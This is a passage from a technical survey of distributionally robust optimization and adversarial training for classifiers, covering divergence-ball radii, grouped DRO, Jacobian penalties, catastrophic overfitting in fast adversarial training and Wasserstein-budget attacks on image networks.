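At a fixed temperature, the objective therefore penalises the variance, not the standard deviation. For the four losses at τ = 5, the expansion gives 0.5405 and the exact value is 0.5424. At τ = 0.5, the expansion gives 0.905, well below the exact value of 0.981.

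*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* shows that as the adversary tilts the weights, the expected loss rises at a rate equal to the variance, so a tilt of 1/τ adds about s²/τ. The divergence term subtracts half of that, leaving the factor of one half in s²/(2τ). For a given radius r, minimising τr + s²/(2τ) over the temperature τ gives τ = s/√(2r). The penalty is then √(2r) times the standard deviation s, as before.

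The weights depend on the losses of the whole dataset, so exact training takes a lot of computation. Ghosh and colleagues solve the adversary's problem on a random subset at each step. A small subset gives a biased gradient, so they enlarge the subset geometrically until it covers all the data.

### How large the radius should be

Because the penalty grows with the square root of the divergence radius, even a small radius matters. Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish three cases by comparing the penalty with the sampling error of the mean loss, which is of order 1/√n. For a divergence ball, the two are comparable when the radius is of order 1/n. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/n, robust training has no effect in the limit; if it shrinks more slowly, the penalty becomes much larger than the sampling error. Blanchet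 and Shapiro recommend this slower rate only when the modeller expects deployment to differ substantially from the training data.

For the first of these purposes, Duchi and co-authors show that, under suitable conditions, a chi-square radius of about 2.7/n, where n is the number of training examples, makes the minimised robust loss an asymptotic 95% upper confidence bound on the lowest expected loss any model in the class can achieve. With 10,000 examples, that radius is 0.00027, whereas balancing the cow photographs requires a radius of 4.26 regardless of how many photographs there are.

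### Tests on rare classes

Duchi and Namkoong aimed to account for sampling error. They use half the chi-square function above and a radius of ρ/n, so their radius is 2ρ/n in the units of the four-loss example. With high probability, their robust objective understates the true loss by at most a term of order 1/n, whereas the ordinary average can be off by order 1/√n.

Whether this gives a better model depends on the problem. Their clearest theoretical case is a median estimation problem that they call specially constructed. In it, ERM has an excess loss of at least 1/√n with a probability of at least 0.088, while the robust estimate's excess loss is almost always below 45 log n/n. With these constants, the robust bound is lower than the ERM bound only above roughly 330,000 observations. The setup of their simulation also favours the robust method, because the loss at the best parameter is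 the same for every example and so has no variance. In 50 dimensions with 100 observations and moderate noise, the average excess loss over 1,200 runs was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for the robust method.

The tests on real data are more informative. In the first, a linear classifier predicted whether HIV-1's protease enzyme cuts a given protein fragment. The dataset has 6,590 fragments, of which the enzyme cuts 1,360, and each fragment has 50,960 features. Duchi and Namkoong trained with the logistic loss on a random nine tenths of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. All the models had the same limit on the sum of the absolute values of their weights.

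| Training | Approximate chi-square radius | Test error | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class | Test logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| ρ = 100 | 0.03 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| ρ = 1,000 | 0.34 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| ρ = 10,000 | 3.4 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

Accuracy rises by about four percentage points on the rare class and barely falls on the common class. If the error within each class stayed the same, error on a population with equal numbers of each would fall from 11.0% to 9.0%. The best result came at a radius thousands of times larger than the one for a confidence bound. A ball of that size contains a population in which about 95% of the fragments belong to the rare class, so it is better understood as protection against shift than as a correction for sampling error.

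The second test used 804,414 Reuters news documents, with a separate linear classifier for each of four topics. Duchi and Namkoong trained on a tenth of the documents and tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Economics was the rarest topic, at about 15% of documents. ERM found 67.6% of the economics documents, and 89.0% of its economics labels were correct. The robust classifier found 76.8% at ρ = 100,000, a chi-square radius of about 2.5, and 86.6% of its economics labels were correct. At ten times that radius it found 79.7%, but only 74.8% of its economics labels were correct.

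In both tests, the test data came from the same source as the training data, so neither involved a real shift. Robust training was compared with ERM and, on the protein data, with norm constraints, but not with the simpler remedy of giving the rare class more weight. That remedy needs only the class labels and might have done as well.

Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the error rate fell while the average logistic loss rose. The training data may partly explain this, since error on the protein task fell there too, from 5.5% to 2.4%. The robust classifier was better than ERM at classifying the original distribution, although a model that had traded average accuracy for robustness would be expected to be worse.

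### When only the error rate counts

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, argue that divergence balls are the wrong tool for classification. Users of a classifier usually care about the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose a classifier gets a share e of the training examples wrong. All its mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by telling them apart and simply gives each of them the same extra weight. The variance of the 0-1 loss is e(1 − e), and for a chi-square ball the worst-case error is

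$$e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}\qquad\text{or 1, if that is smaller}$$

The worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error e, and it increases with e until it reaches 1. So the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove this result for divergence balls in general.

Suppose one classifier looks only at the background of the cow photographs and gets 5% of them wrong, while another recognises the animals and gets 6% wrong, whatever the background. At a radius of 4.26, just large enough to include the balanced collection, the worst-case error is 50% for the first classifier and 55% for the second. The robust criterion therefore selects the background classifier, although it would get half the balanced collection wrong and the other classifier only 6%. This happens because the ball also contains a population that heavily overweights the second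 classifier's scattered mistakes, and the criterion treats that population as just as plausible as the balanced collection. A developer who compares finished models by their worst-case error over such a ball will always pick the one with the lowest ordinary error, unless several reach 100%.

Training uses a smooth loss, for which the collapse is less complete. Hu and colleagues prove that if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for that distribution. They also prove that for any binary classifier, including a deep network, every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on badly misclassified examples. For example, with KL divergence at a temperature of 1, the logistic loss log(1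 + e^(−m)) becomes 1 + e^(−m), so robust training is ordinary training with the exponential loss. The boosting method AdaBoost, which Blanchet and colleagues list among the DRO estimators, uses the same loss.

A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and mislabelled examples, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it does more harm than good in classification. Their experimental results mostly support this. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits, and the unstructured divergence ball gave a higher average test error than ERM on all eight.

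### Replies and grouped sets

The objection is strongest where the 0-1 loss is the right measure of harm. Where the size of an error matters, as in predicting a quantity, Hu and colleagues accept that the steeper loss can give real robustness, provided the data contain no outliers. The result about matching the best classifier also assumes a model with no limits. A linear classifier has to misclassify some examples to get others right, and a different loss changes which ones it misclassifies. The steeper loss also depends on the solution. The theorem therefore does not imply that robust training and ERM find the same classifier, and in the protein results they don't. The lower training error in those results does fit the objection, since one might expect it if the steeper loss simply pushed the classifier harder to correct its mistakes. None of this gives a reason to expect the new decision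 boundary to suit a particular shift.

Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to restrict the adversary. The modeller sorts the training examples into groups, for instance by class, by subcategory or by the place where someone collected them, and the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight. For a chi-square ball of moderate radius, the worst case is then

$$R+\sqrt{r\sum_{g}p_g\,(R_g-R)^2}$$

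where R is the overall loss, p_g the share of group g and R_g its average loss. The penalty now applies to differences between groups, and differences within a group cost nothing. If the groups are usual and unusual backgrounds, the background classifier still has a worst-case error of 50%, but the animal classifier's drops from 55% to 6%, and the criterion picks the right one.

Hu and colleagues tested this by grouping examples by class and measuring the worst-case error over changes in the class proportions, with the same KL radius of 0.5. Four of the eight datasets show the range of results:

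| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM / ungrouped / grouped | Worst-case error over class proportions: ERM / ungrouped / grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7% | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3% | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 10.0 / 11.5 / 12.7% | 14.4 / 15.9 / 13.8% |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2% | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6% |

Grouped training had a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight datasets, all but Satimage. Ungrouped training did so on only two. When the researchers grouped four datasets by subcategory instead, grouped training had the lowest worst-case error on all four and ungrouped training the highest. Reducing the worst-case error can greatly increase the ordinary error. On the Letter data with subcategories, the worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, but the ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

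These tests used exactly the kind of shift that the training was designed to cover, so they don't show how well grouped training works under other shifts. The method assumes that only the proportions of the groups change and that the examples within each group stay typical of it. It also requires the modeller to know which groups matter and to have labels for them. If nobody has recorded the backgrounds, grouping the photographs by animal does not help, because cows on sand then share a weight with cows on grass. If unusual backgrounds make up 5% of the photographs of each animal, they remain 5% of the total whatever the ratio of cows to camels.

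## Adversarially trained image classifiers

Adversarial training penalises a deep image classifier's sensitivity to its input only while the network stays close to linear within the perturbation limit. Training can remove that linearity, and the penalty then disappears with almost no change in the training loss.

The first-order penalty, ε times the average size of the loss gradient, depends only on the gradient at each training image. In a network with many layers, the gradient can change a lot between the image and the edge of the norm ball around it.

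### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

A classifier network computes one score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Write f(x) for the list of logits. In a network built from ReLUs, each unit is either on or off for a given image. As long as an edit δ switches none of them, the logits change linearly:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+J(x)\,\delta$$

The Jacobian J(x) has one row per logit and one column per pixel. Its operator norm is the size of the largest change in the logits that it can produce from an edit of size 1. When the edit and the change in the logits are both measured with the Euclidean norm, this is the spectral norm, or largest singular value.

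Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, study an adversary that pushes the logits as far as possible from their values on the clean image. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta,z_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\big\|\Big]$$

If the whole ball around xᵢ lies inside one linear region, the logits change by J(xᵢ)δ, so the maximum is ε times the largest gain:

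$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta,z_i)+\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\|J(x_i)\|_{\mathrm{op}}\Big]$$

This much follows directly from linearity. The theorem adds that PGD searches for the worst perturbation in the same steps as the power method, a standard algorithm for finding a matrix's largest gain. Take the Euclidean case, and let the current perturbation be εv, where v has length 1. One PGD step then works as follows:

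1. A forward pass gives the change in the logits, εJv. Let u be this change rescaled to length 1.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient of the logit distance with respect to the perturbation, which is Jᵀu.
3. PGD moves along this gradient and projects the result back onto the ball. If the step is very long, the old position no longer matters, and the new v is Jᵀu rescaled to length 1.

Each step therefore multiplies v by JᵀJ and rescales it. Suppose J triples the first pixel's change and leaves the second's as it is. If the two changes start out equal, the ratio between them becomes 9 to 1 after one step and 81 to 1 after two. The gain rises from 2.24 to 2.98 in the first step, already close to the maximum of 3.

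Roth and colleagues prove the result for any combination of the sum, Euclidean and maximum norms, in the limit of infinitely long steps. The shorter steps used in practical PGD seem to make little difference. When they lengthened the steps, robustness rose at first and then levelled off.

The condition that the ball lie within a single linear region is much more restrictive, because a ball of the usual size crosses many ReLU boundaries. Roth and colleagues therefore measured how far networks depart from their linear approximation. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear out to the ε used in training, while ordinary networks did not. The penalty therefore does not describe a network well until adversarial training has made it smooth.

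### Tests of the explicit penalty

Roth and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger WideResNet. They chose the smallest ε at which an attack fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, then tuned each penalty until accuracy on clean images roughly matched that of adversarial training.

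| Training | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WideResNet | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% | very low |
| Adversarial (Euclidean) | 83.6% | 91.8% | much higher |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's largest gain | 84.6% | 91.3% | same as adversarial |
| Global spectral penalty | 81.5% | – | little better than ordinary |

The result was the same on a second dataset of house numbers and with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255, which lets the adversary change each pixel by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

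The global penalty limits the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which bounds the gain everywhere in the input space. It lowered clean accuracy by 12 points but barely changed the singular values at the test images. An ideal classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes, where there are no images. Roth and colleagues argue that a global penalty acts mainly on those sharp changes.

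When the uncertainty set is a 1-Wasserstein ball, the layer-norm bound is a global penalty, whereas an ∞-Wasserstein ball leads to a local one. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both enlarged the linear regions around real images but had no effect on those around random points far from the data.

The experiment supports the theorem less directly than the matching results suggest. Its adversarial training used the usual cross-entropy loss, whereas the theorem concerns distances between logits. The explicit penalty also seems to have used perturbed inputs. Roth and colleagues describe a more numerically stable version that compares the logits at x with those at x + εv, and their listed settings for the penalty include an ε equal to the adversary's. If they used that version, both networks were trained on images outside the dataset, and the comparison can't separate the effect of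 the penalty from the effect of the new images.

### Why the input gradient is a weaker penalty

Penalising the loss gradient at the clean image would take less computation, because it needs no search. For the cross-entropy loss, this gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Roth and colleagues point out that p − y fixes a single direction in logit space, which may not be the one in which the network is most sensitive. The power method finds the most sensitive direction by passing forward and backward through the network several times.

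The loss can be more sensitive to one pixel even when another moves the logits further. For example, a model gives a two-pixel image probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 for three classes, the first of which is correct. Raising the first pixel by one unit lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1. Raising the second pixel by one unit raises the third logit by 10. The loss gradient with respect to the pixels is (0.39, 0.10), so the loss is about four times as sensitive to the first pixel, although the second moves the logits about seven times as far.

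Changing the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 along the gradient leaves the prediction correct. A change of the same size to the second pixel alone causes a misclassification, because it raises the third logit by 5, enough to close its gap of 4.4 to the first. PGD with long steps finds a misclassified point on its third step, because the third class's probability rises as the perturbation moves, which makes its logit contribute more to the gradient. A penalty on the gradient at the original image would mostly reduce the influence of the first pixel.

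A related problem is that a network can reduce its gradient penalty by becoming more confident on the training images, as the linear classifier did when its weights doubled. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, p − y approaches zero, and so does the loss gradient, however large the Jacobian is.

The weakness depends on the architecture. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) finds that a plain gradient penalty performs well on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs, when used with modern vision transformers that have smooth activation functions. The penalty gave 52% accuracy under attack, compared with 56% for the best adversarial training with three PGD steps, and used 60% as much compute. It does much worse with ReLUs. One likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network's logits can jump at the boundary of a linear region,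 whereas smooth activations make the gradient change gradually. In a ReLU network, a small gradient at the image therefore implies little about the gradient across the boundary.

This training used only natural images, so it comes closer than Roth and colleagues' experiment to separating the effect of the penalty from the effect of the perturbed inputs. It still provided most of the protection. The remaining four points could come from the perturbed inputs or from the error in the first-order approximation.

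A more recent method also penalises the most sensitive directions but does not search for them. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) recomputes a small set of directions at each training step. For images of 784 pixels, removing seven such directions from adversarial perturbations removed about two thirds of the effect, while removing seven random directions removed almost none. Training takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. But the argument for fixed directions applies only to small perturbations, and multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better when the perturbation limit is large, as expected, because the penalty relies on a linear approximation.

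### A zero gradient next to a high loss

Even a network with no measurable sensitivity at its training points can be easy to attack. Let the loss at a one-dimensional input x be

$$\ell(x)=\frac{1-\cos 20x}{2}$$

and let the training point be x = 0. The derivative is 10 sin 20x, so both the loss and its gradient are zero there, and a gradient penalty is zero as well. Within a radius of 0.01 the loss reaches only 0.01, and the first-order formula is nearly right. Within a radius of 0.1 it reaches about 0.71.

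The missing term is curvature. The second derivative at zero is 200, so the second-order estimate of the loss is 100r², which gives 0.01 at the smaller radius and 1.0 at the larger. Even this estimate is very inaccurate at the larger radius, though it does indicate danger.

PGD can find this high loss if it starts slightly to one side. At x = 0.02, for instance, the slope is 3.9, and a few steps uphill lead to the edge of the ball. Adversarial training with several steps therefore penalises the curved loss surface, even though the first-order description of its penalty gives zero at this point.

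A single step of fixed length is less reliable. The loss peaks at 1 when x is 0.157 and returns to zero at 0.314, so an attack that starts near x = 0 and moves 0.314 ends at a point where the loss is almost zero.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step attacks are popular because each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full ε at once:

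$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big)$$

If the loss were linear inside the ball, the FGSM perturbation would be the worst one, and FGSM training would apply only the first-order penalty.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed this kind of training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. They measured linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

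For the first 22 or so passes through the data, FGSM did its job, and PGD's average loss was never more than 5% higher than FGSM's. Then the network collapsed within a single pass:

| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, the training attack no longer finds high-loss inputs, so the network in effect receives no penalty. A developer who measured only accuracy under FGSM would think robustness had doubled.

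The collapsed network resembles the cosine example. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the FGSM step on a network that had collapsed during training at a fixed limit. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to give the right answer at the distance where the training attack lands, but not at shorter distances along the same line.

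Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so depth is not the cause. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, so a tiny perturbation switched many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in the deep networks.

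The collapse tends to begin with the images the network is most sensitive to. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their input gradients and trained networks on different subsets. As they lengthened the attack step, networks trained on the images with large gradients collapsed first. A gradient penalty would be largest on these same images. Huang and colleagues prevented the collapse in their tests by giving each image a step inversely proportional to its gradient size.

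### Shorter steps and aligned gradients

An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this helps mainly because it shortens the average perturbation, which improves the linear approximation. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under attack, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The wider variety of perturbations, which was supposed to explain the benefit, mattered little. When they forced every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% with normal PGD. The random start raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robustness was again zero.

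Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on the misalignment itself:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big),\qquad \eta\ \text{random in the ball}$$

Here ℓ(x) is the loss at the image x with its label. GradAlign limits how much the gradient changes direction, but not its size. It is meant to keep the linear approximation valid, so that the single-step attack still finds nearly the worst perturbation and FGSM training still provides the gradient penalty.

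GradAlign prevented the collapse at every limit up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. Training with it took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. GradAlign also prevented the collapse that occurred in two-step PGD training at large limits.

On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM training did not collapse at limits of 2/255 and 4/255, and gradient alignment declined gradually. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three passes through the data but plain FGSM did not, which is the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat these runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

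### Whether linearity is necessary

Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, argue that local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent the collapse but not necessary. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. With GradAlign, robustness never dropped. Without it, accuracy under PGD kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. Accuracy later declined, then recovered while alignment was almost zero.

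That is weak evidence against necessity, because the network was far less accurate than a ResNet, the test used 1,000 images, and the attack was ten-step PGD, which may get stuck where gradients change direction so quickly.

Two studies from 2026 timed the collapse more finely in larger networks. Teymourian and colleagues tracked an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 batch by batch. Gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, but accuracy under PGD and FGSM visibly diverged only around batch 3,825. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured a related quantity, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. Robustness collapsed only after this cosine had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. A network can thus stay robust briefly after losing much of its linearity, but in these runs this loss was an early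 stage of the collapse.

Teymourian and colleagues use this warning to adjust the attack. Their measure, PertAlign, compares the input gradients from before and after the attack step, both of which training already computes. For small steps, PertAlign's distance from 1 depends on how much the curvature of the loss turns the gradient. Their method, SORA, shortens the step when the loss surface curves. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest allowed step almost throughout. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Two earlier remedies that work on the usual benchmarks each scored 1.9% on PathMNIST.

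A method that preserves linearity on one dataset may fail on another. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the earlier methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Whether linearity is sufficient

Pan reports a run that complicates the claim of sufficiency. At the end of training, the cosine between the two attack directions was a high 0.85 on the validation images, and accuracy under ten-step PGD was 59%. On the test images, accuracy was 26% under 50-step PGD and under 8% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation distribution, which is puzzling because the validation images were not part of the training set. The cosine also compares two attacks, whereas GradAlign's measure compares the gradients at two points. The case shows that a high alignment score on a small validation set isn't enough to certify a network,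 but it doesn't refute GradAlign.

Alignment is also only one way to describe the failure. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it used for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. In this comparison, the training perturbation is the trigger. Either account could be true of a network that also loses linearity, and neither shows which change comes first.

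Pan's most useful result concerns why training does not recover after a collapse. In the 100 batches around one collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. The training objective rates the robust and collapsed networks nearly equally, so it does little to push gradient descent back towards the robust one.

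A three-step PGD attack also did not reveal the collapse, and accuracy under it rose to 86%. To check whether training applied the intended penalty, a developer has to test the network with a much stronger attack than the one it was trained on.

### Explicit penalties and multi-step training

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear approximation directly:

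$$\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\langle\delta,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle\,\big|$$

This penalty measures the error in the predicted loss, whereas GradAlign measures how much the gradient changes direction. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step version reached 50.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 49.0% for TRADES, a multi-step method that also penalises the difference between predictions on clean and perturbed images. Under AutoAttack, TRADES did better, with 46.4% compared with 45.8%. A penalty that smooths the loss surface may make gradient-based attacks less effective without making the network equally robust to other attacks.

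Pan compares more recent methods under AutoAttack at 8/255, with baselines from a 2026 benchmark. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets with more classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
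| Pan's single-step method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

GradAlign beats plain multi-step training on all three datasets. However, the benchmark seems to allow weight averaging for the single-step methods too, which would explain why FGSM scores well above zero despite collapsing. GradAlign scores 1.5 to 2.5 points below multi-step training with averaged weights, which would then be the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, weight averaging improves multi-step training by more than the difference between GradAlign and the best method.

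Pan's method resembles Roth and colleagues' explicit penalty. Its objective includes the squared distance between the logits of the clean and the perturbed image, which Pan interprets as an estimate of how fast the logits change along the attack direction. A second term limits the same differences across a batch. Because the attack takes only one step, the direction it finds and penalises may not be the one in which the logits change fastest. Training takes about half as long as it does with a multi-step attack.

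These penalties alone did not stop the collapse. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs ended with less than 8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan's safeguard measures accuracy under ten-step PGD after every pass through the data and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. None of four runs with the safeguard collapsed, though with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as 53%. The safeguard barely helped plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights, so resetting to it does not restore a robust network.

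## Image networks under Wasserstein balls and natural shifts

Making an image network less sensitive to small pixel changes helps against random noise and some kinds of blur, but much less reliably against fog, low contrast or different lighting, which move an image much farther than a Wasserstein ball of the usual radius allows. Training on images that show these effects has helped far more than the gradient penalty.

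### A price instead of a limit

Instead of limiting how far each image may move, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, put a price on movement. They fix the price λ in the duality formula for Wasserstein balls, drop the radius, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x}\Big[\ell\big(\theta,(x,y_i)\big)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|_2^2\Big]$$

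At each training step, the algorithm starts from an original image, takes 15 gradient steps to increase the expression in brackets, and then updates the network on the resulting image.

A large penalty λ on distance makes this search reliable. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most H per unit of distance, the loss curves upwards by at most H in any direction, and subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of 2λ. When 2λ exceeds H, the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. Sinha and colleagues prove that, when λ is large enough, training converges to a stationary point about as fast as ordinary training. ReLU networks do not meet the condition because their gradients jump, and finding the worst perturbation for them is NP-hard. They therefore recommend smooth activation functions such as the exponential linear unit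 (ELU).

A large λ also keeps the perturbations short. If the gradient at an image has size g, the best distance to move is about g/(2λ), and the move raises the bracketed expression by about g²/(4λ). Training with a fixed λ therefore penalises the mean squared gradient, whereas training with a fixed 2-Wasserstein radius penalises the root-mean-square gradient. When λ is fixed, the radius is a result of training and equals the root-mean-square distance that the images moved.

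The duality formula also certifies that, for any radius r, the worst-case loss is at most λr² plus the average of the maxima above. To cover the whole population and not just a fixed set of images, this bound needs an extra term for sampling error, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical use. The bound is also guaranteed only if the search reaches each maximum. If the search stops short, the computed average is too low and the total may fall below the worst-case loss.

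The loss (1 − cos 20x)/2 from the previous section shows why the guarantee covers only small or moderate perturbations. Its curvature reaches 200, so the search is guaranteed to find the point with the highest penalised loss only when the weight on squared distance is above 100. At such weights that point is the training point itself, so robust training adds nothing to the ordinary loss, although the loss reaches 0.71 at a distance of 0.1. At a weight of 45 the highest point is near x = 0.1, but the search starts at the training point, where the gradient is zero, and never moves. The certificate at a weight of 100 still accounts for the higher loss nearby, because it allows for a loss of up to 100 × 0.1² = 1.0 at radius 0.1.

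Later theory removes the smoothness condition from the statistical part of the argument. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) covers ReLU networks with bounded inputs and parameters. It proves that, when the transport budget is of order 1/√n, with high probability the robust training loss of every model in the class is at least as high as its true loss. This result covers sampling error, not a shift after training. It also assumes that someone can compute the robust loss, and Sinha and colleagues needed smoothness for that step. Le and Malick also identify a critical radius above which some model in the class has a worst-case loss equal to its highest loss on any possible input, which makes the guarantee for that model uninformative.

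### Digits and a balancing pole

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with a smooth convolutional network and compared it with ERM and three forms of adversarial training, including PGD. All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under PGD attack, the network trained with their method made the fewest errors, whether the attack limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm or its maximum norm.

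This network also seems to have received the intended penalty. When Sinha and colleagues attacked every network with the same trade-off between raising the loss and moving the image, the average squared distance test images moved differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for theirs. A short distance implies a small gradient near the image.

The search problem was concave for 98% of the training images. When the penalty was halved, the problem was non-concave for more than 10% of them, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Adversarial training with a maximum-norm limit did better against large perturbations.

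Only one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments involved a natural shift. An agent learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary, penalised for intervening, nudged the state that followed each action. They then changed the physics and compared this robust agent with an ordinary one. Under the original physics, both lasted about 400 steps, the maximum for an episode. With a pole of twice the mass, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With a pole of half the length, the robust agent lasted 400 and the ordinary one 245, and with gravity five times as strong, 399 and 190.

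These gains are large, given that training never included the new physics. A likely reason is that a heavier pole changes each step of the motion only slightly, much as the small perturbations in training do, whereas fog does not change an image in such small steps.

### Sharing the budget unevenly

Most tests of image networks set the same limit on the perturbation of every image, even when the training method uses a Wasserstein ball that limits only the average perturbation. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2023) built attacks that can perturb some images more than others within that average.

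Suppose four correctly classified images lie 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 from the decision boundary. An attack that can move each image by up to 0.5 causes two errors. A 2-Wasserstein attack of radius 0.5 can move the images by different amounts, as long as the squared distances sum to at most 4 × 0.25 = 1. Moving the first three images to the boundary takes 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.53, so this attack causes three errors.

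The attack of Bai and colleagues works like PGD, except that each image moves by an amount that depends on its gradient and the projection limits the average movement of the whole test set. They applied it to leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained classifiers. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm:

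| Attack | Networks trained for the maximum norm | Networks trained for the Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budget (AutoAttack) | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Uneven budget, cross-entropy loss | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Uneven budget, corrected loss | 45.5% | 61.7% |

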